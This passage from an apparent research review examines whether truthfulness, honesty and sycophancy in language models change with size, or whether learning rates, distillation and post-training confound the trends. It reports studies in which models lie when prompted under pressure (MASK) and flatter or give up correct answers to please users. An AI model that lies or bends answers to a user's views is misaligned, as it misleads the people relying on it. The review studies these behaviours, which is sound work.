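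Molybog and colleagues saw instability grow with size in their runs at Meta. The 546B model had prominent spikes, the 65B model had moderate ones, and the 30B and 7B models never diverged sharply. However, the batch size also grew 32-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and the learning rate fell about fivefold.

According to one theory, the Adam optimizer can enter a state where its updates are large but almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss. This is more likely in deep models trained with large batches. The apparent link between model size and instability could therefore come partly from batch size.

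*K2-Horizon* shows that larger models are not always less stable in training. Three of its dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, trained on the same 22T-token corpus with the same batch size. The K2 Team had to roll back training by more than 250 steps once for the 3.7B model, 43 times for the 7B and 13 times for the 32B. The team doesn't explain why the 7B run needed so many more rollbacks.

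The effect of a loss spike on a size trend depends on the remedy. If the PaLM team skipped 200 to 500 batches after each of 20 spikes, the 540B model missed 4,000 to 10,000 batches. That is a real difference in data between sizes, but the skipped text was apparently ordinary, so skipping it probably has little effect on truthfulness or sycophancy.

Changing the learning rate is more of a concern. *COPUS* notes that when training became unstable, OPT's developers lowered the learning rate and then restarted. This changes the recipe partway through a run, and only for models whose training was unstable.

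Developers may also lower the learning rate in advance. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* used a rate of 1e-4 for all its 40-layer models, including those with 1.2B parameters, because some with 570M parameters had spikes at 3e-4. It kept 3e-4 for its 24-layer models. This was reasonable for comparing models of the same depth and size, but its 285M and 1.2B models differ in learning rate as well as size.

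Some techniques for stabilizing training are part of the architecture. Four of the K2 models split each layer's features into groups and normalize each group separately, which limits how large any single value can become. The 3.7B model has two groups, and the 7B and 32B models have four. The 0.9B and 375B models use ordinary normalization. A comparison across the whole family therefore includes a switch from ordinary to grouped normalization and another switch back.

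### What distillation does to a size trend

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers often use a larger model as the teacher to improve a small one cheaply. The student may pick up the teacher's tendencies along with its skills, in which case its behaviour is weaker evidence of what a model of its size would do if trained without a teacher.

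A simple model shows the effect. Let $A(N)$ be the alignment property when each size trains alone, and let $w$ be the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closes:

$$A_{\text{distilled}}(N) = (1-w)\,A(N) + w\,A(N_{\text{teacher}})$$

If the largest member teaches all the others and $w$ is the same for each, the slope of the trend is multiplied by $1-w$. Suppose, hypothetically, that models trained without a teacher flatter users in 10% of answers at 1B, 20% at 10B and 30% at 100B. With $w=0.5$, the figures become 20%, 25% and 30%, which halves the trend. If only the 1B model learns from the 100B model, and $w$ is 0.75, the original figures become 25%, 20% and 30%. Flattery then seems to fall before it rises, although the underlying effect of size hasn't changed.

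A teacher from outside the family can shift the small models in any direction. If the teacher flatters users in 50% of answers and $w$ is 0.75, the 1B model flatters them in 40%, so the smallest model in the family now looks like the worst.

Distillation changes what the student learns from, so choosing a better learning rate for the student would not restore the original trend. Distillation is therefore a separate confound, not an optimization artifact as defined earlier. Testing a version of the small model from before distillation would avoid this confound, if the developer released one.

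The 0.9B model in *K2-Horizon* is a partial example. The K2 Team refined it by distillation from several teachers, whereas the larger models had supervised fine-tuning at that stage, so post-training differed by size. The teachers may have been specialized versions of the 0.9B model itself, so it may not have inherited behaviour from the larger models.

Pretraining on text that other models wrote raises a related problem, which is smaller when every size gets the same text. About 10T tokens of the K2 pretraining data are synthetic. Four of the models share one corpus, so the synthetic text can influence all four without making their pretraining data differ.

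Anthropic's early papers also use the term "context distillation" for training a model to behave as it would with a particular prompt, even when the prompt is absent. The teacher is the same model with the prompt, so nothing passes from a large model to a small one.

### Post-training often varies more than pretraining

The K2 Team writes that its recipes differ most across sizes in post-training, which it adapted to what each model could do. For the 375B model, the team trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, merged them, and fine-tuned the result on 330B tokens. The 3.7B and 7B models got 250B tokens of fine-tuning, followed by a short stage of preference training to stop them repeating themselves. For the 0.9B model, the usual mathematics training made the outputs too uniform, so the team alternated mathematics with coding.

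These choices probably made each model more useful, but they make the finished models hard to compare by size. If the 7B model were more sycophantic than the 375B model, the cause could be its size, its shorter fine-tuning or its extra preference stage.

When OpenAI turned GPT-3 models into InstructGPT, it used the same 6B reward model to score answers during reinforcement learning for every model size (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Reward models with 175B parameters could reach a lower loss, but they were less stable to train and needed much more compute to use, while the 6B model was stable across a wide range of learning rates.

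The InstructGPT models shared a reward model, so differences between them can't come from having different reward models. But that reward model had far fewer parameters than the 175B model it scored, and more than the smallest models. A large model may exploit a small reward model's weaknesses more easily, so a trend across these models could depend on their size relative to the reward model as well as on size itself.

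Short descriptions of post-training can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) mentions "a fixed learning rate" for its preference models, which predict which of two answers people prefer. In context, this means the rate stayed constant during training, so that the learning curve also shows the effect of more data. The phrase doesn't establish that every model size had the same rate.

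### How much scaling papers report

The survey of 51 scaling-law papers by Li and colleagues includes some counts beyond those given earlier:

- 28 describe the curve fitting, meaning how the researchers fitted a formula to their results.
- 19 provide analysis code.
- 13 train models larger than 2B parameters.

Their text also says that 23 papers do not describe "the optimization process", which here means curve fitting, not model training. The 23 are the 51 papers minus the 28 that describe it. Training setups are much better reported. In one place, the text gives the papers with code as 19 out of 42, which conflicts with the total of 51 used elsewhere.

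Even in the 40 papers that describe their training setup, the models may not be adequately tuned. A paper counts as describing its setup if it lists one learning rate for all sizes, even if no other was tested. The survey also covers image models, game-playing systems and other fields, and mostly concerns loss or task performance.

No comparable count seems to exist for papers on alignment trends. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) comes closest, with a table that sorts reported trends by risk and direction. Most of the comparisons involve two to five sizes within one family. Canale doesn't count how many of the papers report their training settings or tune them at each size.

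So few sizes make it hard to tell a trend from chance. If scores were random and unrelated to size, two models would always line up in rising or falling order, three would do so one time in three, and five would do so one time in 60.

### Which claims each family can support

Pythia gives the strongest support for claims about the effect of size in pretrained models, up to 12B parameters, because every model in the suite has the same data, data order, training length and batch size. The main doubt is whether its inherited learning rates suit the small models as well as the large ones.

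GPT-3 supports similar claims over a much wider range, from 125M to 175B parameters. Its batch size grows with model size, so a trend could reflect both model size and batch size, though larger models may reasonably need larger batches. Anthropic's series keeps training tokens and model shape constant, but its pretraining appendix doesn't give the settings needed to judge whether all seven sizes were trained equally well.

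The K2 family can support a claim about size if the comparison uses only the dense 3.7B, 7B and 32B models, at checkpoints from before post-training. These models had the same corpus, batch size and number of steps in pretraining, and their learning rates follow one rule. The K2 Team also found that their loss curves have nearly the same shape after rescaling, as one would expect if the settings suit each size about equally well. This match isn't proof, since learning rates that were too low by the same factor at every size might also produce it. The three sizes also span less than a factor of ten.

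Trends across the finished K2 models describe released products. The same is true of InstructGPT, unless the researcher can show that the rest of its post-training was the same at each size. This caution also applies to PaLM, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma and OLMo 2 until someone has compared the recipes of the particular models in a study, because models that share a family name may not share a recipe.

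Claims about products are still useful. A company choosing between the 7B and 32B versions of a model needs to know which one flatters users more, whatever the reason. But that result is a poor basis for predicting how the next generation will behave, because its developers may change the training recipe again.

Even Pythia, GPT-3 and the K2 base models each provide only one curve, with settings taken from precedent or a rule. None provides a tuned curve for comparison, so a trend measured on these families isn't enough to determine how much of it is an optimization artifact.

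## Truthfulness and honesty in larger models

The best-known claim that an alignment property worsens with size comes from *TruthfulQA* (2021), the benchmark on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote its 817 questions, which some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, superstition or conspiracy theory. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the 350M version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror," while the 175B version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

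An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a small model's empty reply counts, as would "No comment". A person with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the best model.

### The fall in truthfulness among early models

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-2, the open GPT-Neo/J models, and UnifiedQA, a family fine-tuned for question answering. They gave the three GPT families the same prompt, a list of ordinary trivia questions, and human graders scored the answers. In each GPT family, the largest model was the least truthful. UnifiedQA's truthfulness fell from 58.0% at 60M parameters to 54.0% at 2.8B, with a low of 49.7% in between.

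| Model | True answers | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6% | 10.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 37.9% | 16.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 40.0% | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.8% | 18.2% | 8.6% |

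From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, the share of true answers fell by 16.6 points, entirely because fewer answers were true but uninformative. Those fell by 20.6 points, while true and informative answers rose by 4. Larger models gave specific answers more often, and most of those answers were false.

Lin and colleagues attribute the false answers to imitation. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, and people often write that broken mirrors bring bad luck. A larger model predicts human text better, so it also reproduces more human mistakes. To check that odd phrasing wasn't confusing the larger models, the researchers turned each question into plain trivia by changing one to three words. Larger models answered the trivia more truthfully in every model family. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the original results.

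Two features of the comparison exaggerate the trend. The first is how they chose the questions. They tested one batch on the 175B GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, then wrote another 380 without this filter. On the unfiltered questions, GPT-3's average truth scores from smallest to largest were 0.378, 0.316, 0.258 and 0.284, so the 175B model did slightly better than the 6.7B one. Filtering seems to explain the last step of the decline but not the earlier ones. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the Gopher paper, notes that the filter puts the 175B model at a disadvantage, and that the other model families show the same pattern even though the questions weren't filtered against them.

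The second is that GPT-Neo/J combines models from two projects. Its score falls 16.8 points in total, and 13.2 of those points come between GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J 6B, which different developers trained with different software. That step changes the training recipe as well as the size.

### Whether tuning could explain the fall

Lin and colleagues used the same questions, prompt and method of generating answers for every model in a family, but they took the models as released. Nobody is known to have tuned GPT-3's learning rates at each size.

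Poor tuning would probably make a small model look more truthful, because a badly trained model gives more empty answers, which count as true. The multiple-choice version of the test compares the probabilities a model assigns to true and false answers. A badly trained model should score close to chance on this version, but most of the tested models scored below chance, and larger ones did worse. If a shared recipe suited large models better than small ones, tuning the small ones should therefore flatten the trend.

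Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, followed Pythia models through pretraining. The 12B model's scores on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA fell as training went on, and larger models lost more than smaller ones. A model's size doesn't change during training, so learning more from the text can lower truthfulness without any increase in size. A poor learning rate, or anything else that slows a small model's learning, may therefore keep its score up.

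Still, untuned settings are unlikely to explain the whole trend. The largest GPT-3 model tested has 175B parameters, 500 times as many as the smallest, which has 350M. For the trend to vanish, better settings would have to make the smallest model reproduce popular misconceptions as reliably as the largest does. More plausibly, untuned settings made the trend look somewhat steeper than it is, but nobody has measured by how much.

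The prompt affected truthfulness much more than model size did. The 175B model gave 58.1% true answers with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness and 12.5% with one that encouraged falsehood, a range nearly three times the difference between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models. The truthfulness prompt mostly made the model noncommittal, since answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Lin and colleagues varied the prompt only at 175B, so this experiment can't show whether prompting changes how truthfulness scales with model size.

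### A reversal that began with a prompt

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Without the prompt's influence, Anthropic's early research models became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had. With it, larger models seemed to score higher on TruthfulQA than smaller ones, although the gain for the largest was slight. Anthropic's researchers wrote the prompt before TruthfulQA was available, so they couldn't have fitted it to the questions.

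The TruthfulQA scores come from models after context distillation, which trains the prompt's effect into the weights, although Canale lists this result as an effect of the prompt. Anthropic ran only the 52B model with the prompt, stored its predictions, and fine-tuned every size on them, so the smaller models learned from a larger one.

This makes the reversed trend hard to interpret. If every student had copied the teacher perfectly, all sizes would have scored the same. Any remaining slope depends partly on how well each size learned the teacher's behaviour, which in turn depends on the learning rate and number of training steps. Anthropic's description of the distillation gives the data mixture but neither of those settings. An untuned setting could have produced part of the reversal. Pretraining settings can't explain the reversal by themselves, because the models with and without distillation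 started from the same pretrained weights.

Toxicity in the same models is a cleaner example of a prompt changing a trend. Without the prompt, the toxicity of generated text rose steadily with model size, but with the prompt, it appeared to fall with size. Both curves come from the same trained weights, so tuning can't explain the difference. The prompted version also explicitly asked for a non-toxic completion, and larger models may have followed that instruction better.

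### What the reversals favour

Later results collected by Lin and colleagues show truthfulness rising with size again, but slowly, among the larger Gopher and InstructGPT models. A straight-line extrapolation from just three model sizes put an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ parameters at only 48% on the multiple-choice test.

Size alone can't explain these reversals, since Anthropic's models scored worse with size before distillation and better with size after it. Post-training could explain InstructGPT's reversal, but Gopher had none. Its developers filtered the pretraining text more heavily for quality. They also presented all the answer options at once, after a prompt that described a "highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI", whereas Lin and colleagues had scored each answer separately. Gopher's results therefore combine changes in data, prompt and test format.

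More recent base models also improve with size, even when the researchers testing them do no post-training. On Canale's two-choice version of TruthfulQA, the 0.5B Qwen2.5 base model gave false answers 53% of the time, compared with 12% for the 72B model. TruthfulQA had been public for years by then, so some of the improvement may be because the models had already seen the questions.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared benchmark scores for 63 base models from 16 families. Reasoning and truthfulness moved in opposite directions below a critical size of about 3.5B parameters and rose together above it, though the uncertainty range is wide (2.9B to 13.4B). The critical size shifted with the training data, architecture and recipe. Among Qwen models of the same size, Amin's measure of how closely the two abilities move together was 0.025 in one generation and 0.830 in another with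 more carefully chosen data. A 1B Phi model trained on curated data matched 10B models trained on web text.

This comparison can't isolate data quality, because released models differ in too many other ways. But a turning point that moves by a factor of ten can't be a fixed consequence of size. The reversals suggest that the causes are data and prompting, along with post-training that makes a prompt's effect permanent. The tuning explanation is untested, because none of these comparisons changed only the optimizer settings.

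### Measuring honesty separately

Truthfulness concerns whether an answer is correct, and honesty concerns whether it matches what the model believes. A model that wrongly believes that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and says so, is honest but untruthful. A model that gives the correct answer when asked neutrally but warns of arthritis in an advertisement for hand cream is dishonest. TruthfulQA would mark the arthritis claim false in both cases.

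Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the two properties separately with 1,500 examples. Each has a factual proposition and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, for instance while playing a role in which the truth is inconvenient. For most types of example, the procedure is:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. In separate conversations, it answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. Yes-or-no propositions get two further indirect questions.
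3. A second language model extracts the claim made in each response.
4. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A claim under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as inaccurate.

This definition of belief requires only consistent answers and doesn't settle whether models believe things as people do. The automated procedure matched the labels that Ren and colleagues assigned by hand on 86.4% of 150 examples.

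Across 27 models from five families, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.873), while honesty fell (−0.599). Ren and colleagues summarize this as larger models being more accurate but not more honest, although they plot the results against compute rather than model size.

### Why weak models look honest on MASK

The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so evasive answers and examples where it has no consistent belief count in its favour. A weak model can therefore look honest because it doesn't know enough to lie. When Ren and colleagues left out examples without a consistent belief, the negative correlation between scale and honesty became weaker. It disappeared when they also counted an example as a lie if the model lied in any of ten attempts.

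Their scores for individual models can be compared within families. The last column below, calculated from those scores, shows lies as a share of clear statements (answers that were either honest or lies).

| Family | Sizes | Lies, all examples (%) | Lies, clear statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 15.4, 26.9, 33.8, 39.0, 47.7, 43.9, 49.2 | 49, 51, 52, 57, 64, 60, 68 |
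| Qwen1.5 | 7B, 32B, 72B, 110B | 35.1, 42.5, 47.8, 35.6 | 56, 64, 66, 56 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 23.5, 43.5, 28.0 | 56, 62, 56 |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 21.5, 24.7, 26.7 | 44, 46, 49 |

In Qwen2.5, the rate of lying more than triples with size, but among clear statements it rises only from 49% to 68%. Much of that increase comes from small models making fewer clear statements. The rest may be a real increase in lying, but the pattern doesn't hold in every family. In Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.1, the largest model lied less than the next largest.

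Ren and colleagues kept the prompts and scoring constant but tested finished chat models, whose post-training may differ between sizes. Llama 2 70B lied on 26.7% of examples and Llama 3.1 70B on 43.5%, a bigger difference than across all sizes of Llama 2. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores largely to design decisions and fine-tuning, which could have produced the correlation with compute. Poor tuning could also have made the trend steeper by leaving small models without consistent beliefs.

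Their attempts to improve honesty show how easily the ranking of larger and smaller models can change. An instruction to be honest raised the score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 points and that of the 13B model by 8.8. Training adapters to push the models' internal states toward honesty raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Adding these gains to the scores in the table puts the 7B model ahead with the instruction (90.7% to 84.1%) and the 13B model ahead with the adapters (88.4% to 85.1%).

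Other interventions have changed honesty by as much or more at a fixed size. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports raising Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activations during generation. On LIARS' BENCH, another test of lying, the weight edit in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) lowered honesty by 3.1 points in the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model and raised it by 75.5 points in the 32B model, so an intervention after training can greatly change a size trend. Before editing, honesty in the Falcon3 family was 54.6% at 1B, 90.8% at 7B and 72.1% at 10B, so it did not rise steadily with size.

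### DeepSight's comparison of larger and smaller models

In a more recent comparison, by contrast, larger models scored higher on honesty. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average MASK score of 0.47 for open models above 30B parameters and 0.40 for those at or below 30B, and describes this as a trade-off between efficiency and honesty.

The smaller group consists of Mistral-Small-24B, InternLM3-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which all score between 39% and 42%. The larger group is more varied:

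- Kimi-K2-Thinking: 63.9%
- Llama-3.3-70B: 46.2%
- GLM-4.5-Air: 45.0%
- DeepSeek-R1: 41.3%
- Qwen2.5-72B: 39.7%

Removing Kimi-K2-Thinking lowers the larger group's average to 0.43 and eliminates more than half the gap. Qwen2.5-72B scores lower than three of the four smaller models. The groups also differ in developer, model generation and how many of their models were trained for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen is the only family in both groups, and its two models come from different generations.

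Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap among closed models, where "Flash" versions averaged 0.38 and the others averaged 0.57. But the Flash models come from Google and ByteDance, while the others come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.752, the non-Flash average would be about 0.48.

These comparisons held only the benchmark constant, so differences in post-training, rather than size, could explain the entire gap. In another example, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% on MASK, while most of the other models it compared scored around 45%.

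### The missing tuned curve

No one seems to have trained a model family with settings tuned at each size and then measured its truthfulness or honesty. Canale's experiment on correcting false answers covers seven model sizes but uses one fine-tuning recipe for all of them.

In the most relevant experiment, Yano and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule and found that TruthfulQA scores moved by about 3 points, more than the difference between their two model sizes. The original drop in GPT-3's scores works out to about 6 points per tenfold increase in size. The two experiments scored different models in different ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a 3-point effect from the schedule would be large enough to matter.

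## Sycophancy in larger models

The claim that sycophancy grows with model size rests mainly on two early studies, one of Anthropic's models and one of Google's. Both tested whether a model repeats an opinion the user has just expressed. More recent studies mostly test whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, and they tend to find that larger models do so less often.

### Repeating a user's opinion

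In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used prompts in which a user describes themselves and then asks a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. These questions have no agreed answer. The prompt ends partway through the assistant's reply, with words such as "I believe the better option is", and the option with the higher probability counts as the model's choice.

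Among Anthropic models of up to 52B parameters, larger ones agreed with the user more often. Agreement was similar after various amounts of preference training, including none, so the trend was already present in the pretrained models. Perez has said that these models were not trained with context distillation, which rules out the complication that affected Anthropic's TruthfulQA results.

The blogger nostalgebraist then ran the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models and reported the results in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The original davinci model agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, where chance is 50%. Adding the missing words at the end of the prompt changed these figures only to 56.7% and 52.6%, and using the original scoring method made little difference. Two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and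 text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. Pretrained models from two developers therefore showed different trends on the same questions, which size alone can't explain but differences in pretraining data or settings could.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested PaLM on the same three sets of questions in the same format. Agreement rose by 19.8% from 8B to 62B parameters and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B (these seem to be percentage points). Instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions) raised agreement by 26.0% in the 8B model, more than scaling the base model from 8B to 62B did.

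When the researchers removed the users' opinions from the prompts, the models didn't favour the answers those users would have liked, so the trend isn't explained by larger models happening to share the users' views. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at identifying which option matches the user's opinion. If so, a small model may look independent because it can't identify that option.

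They also tested false sums such as "1 + 1 = 956446". When the user stated no opinion, every instruction-tuned PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, models of all sizes tended to agree too, including the larger ones that could otherwise recognize such sums as false.

The prompts were the same for every PaLM model, but the main text doesn't give the learning rate for each size. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned all the instruction-tuned models for 1,000 steps on examples where a claim's truth didn't depend on the user's opinion. Agreement fell by 8.8% in the 8B model, 4.7% in the ordinary 62B model and 10.0% in a second 62B model that had extra pretraining. The gap between the two 62B models was larger than the gap between the 8B model and either of them.

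### Giving up a correct answer

Weak models have the same advantage here as on MASK, because a model can only give up a correct answer if it had one first. Suppose researchers ask two models 1,000 factual questions, then ask them again while suggesting a wrong answer to each question.

| Invented data | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without pressure | 300 | 800 |
| Correct answers given up | 75 | 120 |
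| Given up, as a share of all questions | 7.5% | 12% |
| Given up, as a share of correct answers | 25% | 15% |

The large model looks worse if the researchers divide the number of correct answers it gave up by all questions, and better if they divide by the answers it originally got right. Poor tuning can also distort the rate over all questions. If a bad learning rate left the small model with only 200 correct answers, and it still gave up a quarter of them, that rate would fall to 5%.

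Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, used the second measure. They asked 14 instruction-tuned models about 42,000 factual questions and worded the user's claim in 21 ways. Larger models gave up correct answers less often, with most of the improvement between 1B and 10B parameters, but they were no better at correcting their mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer.

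Counting only correct answers doesn't fully remove the effect of knowledge, because a model can be more confident in some correct answers than in others. On geography questions, the models in the study by Seo and colleagues gave up 43% of their correct answers to the hardest questions and 11% of those to the easiest. If a small model is barely confident in a larger share of its correct answers than a large model is, it will give up a larger share of them even if it is no more susceptible to pressure.

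### Truth margin and sensitivity to pressure

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separated these two effects in 56 open models from six families, with 0.3B to 32B parameters. Each question offered a true answer $a$ and a plausible false answer $b$. The truth margin is the model's preference for the true answer before anyone applies pressure:

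$$S_0 = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$$

Under pressure of type $t$, the same difference becomes $S_t$. The shift $\Delta S_t = S_t - S_0$ measures the model's sensitivity. A model flips when its margin goes from positive to negative, so the push toward the false answer must be larger than the truth margin.

For example, suppose one model gives the true answer a 60% chance and the false one 40%, while another gives them 95% and 5%. Their truth margins are about 0.4 and 2.9. If the two models are equally sensitive to pressure, the same pressure might lower both margins by 2. The first model's probability for the true answer then falls to 17%, so it switches to the false answer. The second model's falls to 72%, so it keeps the true one.

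The study used 13 kinds of social cue. Eight endorsed the false answer. Four of these stated the user's belief in it at different levels of certainty, and the other four invoked a majority, a random person, an expert or a bribe. Average flip rates for these eight ranged from 17% to 55%, and the expert cue had the highest. The remaining five cues described the user or offered a reward without endorsing an answer, and each flipped less than 1% of answers.

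De Marez and colleagues kept only cases where the model preferred the true answer without pressure, and compared models on shared cases. The table gives the median changes in log-odds. A positive number in the last column means pressure moved the model less.

| Comparison | Change in truth margin | Change in resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest to largest base model in a family | +2.88 | −0.85 |
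| Smallest to largest instruction-tuned model in a family | +7.68 | +1.44 |
| Base to instruction-tuned model of the same size | +10.75 | −2.67 |

Larger models held true answers more firmly, with or without instruction tuning. Larger base models were also slightly more sensitive to pressure, though the direction varied between individual cases, while larger instruction-tuned models were less sensitive.

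When the researchers grouped questions by how firmly each model held its answers, flip rates fell clearly with size among instruction-tuned models. Among base models, flip rates showed no clear trend, even though the larger model had the higher margin under pressure in 81% of comparisons. Many of those gains were in cases that didn't cross the flipping threshold, so flip rates alone miss much of the effect of size.

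Among models of the same size, instruction tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same cases. Nearly all of this benefit came through the truth margin. The apparent loss of resistance mostly reflects the wider range of margins in instruction-tuned models. After adjusting for that range, De Marez and colleagues could not distinguish the loss from zero.

Above 7B parameters, the instruction-tuned version was usually more robust than its base model. Below 7B, the results were mixed, and where instruction tuning did harm, the harm was often large. The instruction-tuned versions are the developers' finished models, so differences in post-training between small and large models could explain this pattern. The comparison's 28,704 paired observations also cover only 87 distinct questions.

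### Social judgment and vision

*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) asked nine models to judge social situations, for example whether a user had behaved badly in a conflict. Each situation appeared in eight versions, for instance with a confident user or one seeking reassurance. The score measures how often a model's judgment differs between two versions of the same situation. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest average score, but scores varied widely among models of 7B to 14B parameters.

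The 70B model was the only one above 14B, so the comparison provides little evidence about a trend at larger sizes. A model also scores zero if it sides with the user in all eight versions or in none, so a low score doesn't mean that a model is less sycophantic. Huang and colleagues describe their analysis of size as exploratory.

*SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) reports a much stronger correlation, $r=-0.96$, but from only six vision-language models, which process both images and text. The models range from 450M to 8B parameters, and the study lists a different developer for each, so size varies together with almost everything else about how the models were built.

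The smallest model has a large influence on the result. The correlation calculated from the other five models' scores is about −0.71, which isn't statistically significant with so few points. The study's two 7B models also have different sycophancy rates, 10.5% and 6.0%.

The study also defines sycophancy unusually. Each model scored how well a portrait matched a written description, with no user opinion to agree with, and an evaluation counted as sycophantic if it gave a high score while citing little of the evidence. A model that tends to give high scores has more chances to count as sycophantic, and the smallest model's average score was 88.8 out of 100, compared with 56.0 for the largest.

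Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, found the opposite trend in most of the vision-language families they tested. They asked models about objects in an image but offered only wrong answers, then asked whether the question contained a mistake. If a model chose a wrong answer and also acknowledged the mistake, they counted this as a form of sycophancy. If it denied the mistake, even after being told not to be sycophantic, they called this authority bias.

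A model that doesn't detect the mistake can't count as sycophantic under this definition. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, total sycophancy was 0.2% at 3B parameters and 58.4% at 72B, while authority bias fell from 93.1% to 16.4%. Much of the apparent growth in sycophancy could therefore come from better detection of the mistake. In one LLaVA-NeXT family, however, total sycophancy fell from 54.6% at 7B to 2.7% at 34B.

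### How preference training can increase sycophancy

Post-training can change sycophancy without a change in model size. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints of 7B to 8B parameters from different stages of training. Every base model already shifted toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source.

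The results were different in conversation. When a user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept it, while every post-trained model dropped it more often than its base model did. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones. The larger truth margins that De Marez and colleagues found in bigger models may therefore offer little protection against user objections.

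Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how preference training could have such effects. In the standard mathematical description, reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the base model's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, into

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer and $r$ is its reward. The number $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training favours high-reward answers over staying close to the base model.

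Suppose that every answer agreeing with a user's false belief gets a reward $\Delta$ higher than every answer correcting it. If the base model agrees with probability $p$, the trained model agrees with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

With $\beta\Delta=1$, a base model that agrees 50% of the time rises to 73%, while one that agrees 5% of the time rises to only 12.5%. The same pressure has less effect on the second model because it rarely produces the answers the reward favours. A larger, more accurate model could therefore end up less sycophantic than a smaller one after identical preference training.

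Optimization pressure can also differ between model sizes. If a small and a large model both start at a 20% sycophancy rate, and training applies $\beta\Delta=0.5$ to the small one and $\beta\Delta=1$ to the large one, they end at 29% and 40%. The gap comes entirely from how strongly each model was optimized, even though it looks like inverse scaling.

Training both models for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee equal pressure. The formula describes the result of training that has nearly converged. If training stops earlier, the learning rate affects how far each model has moved. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, which could leave them less optimized after the same number of steps. But a larger model might learn the reward faster, which would have the opposite effect.

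More optimization against a reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief. Generating more candidate answers and choosing the one with the highest reward increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on prompts where corrections scored higher.

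*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that reinforcement learning had mixed effects on sycophancy in a 52B Anthropic model that Perez and colleagues had also studied. During training, the model increasingly adapted its feedback and factual answers to the user, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated the user's mistakes. This difference between kinds of sycophancy may help explain why Perez and colleagues, who measured agreement with users' opinions, saw little effect from the number of training steps.

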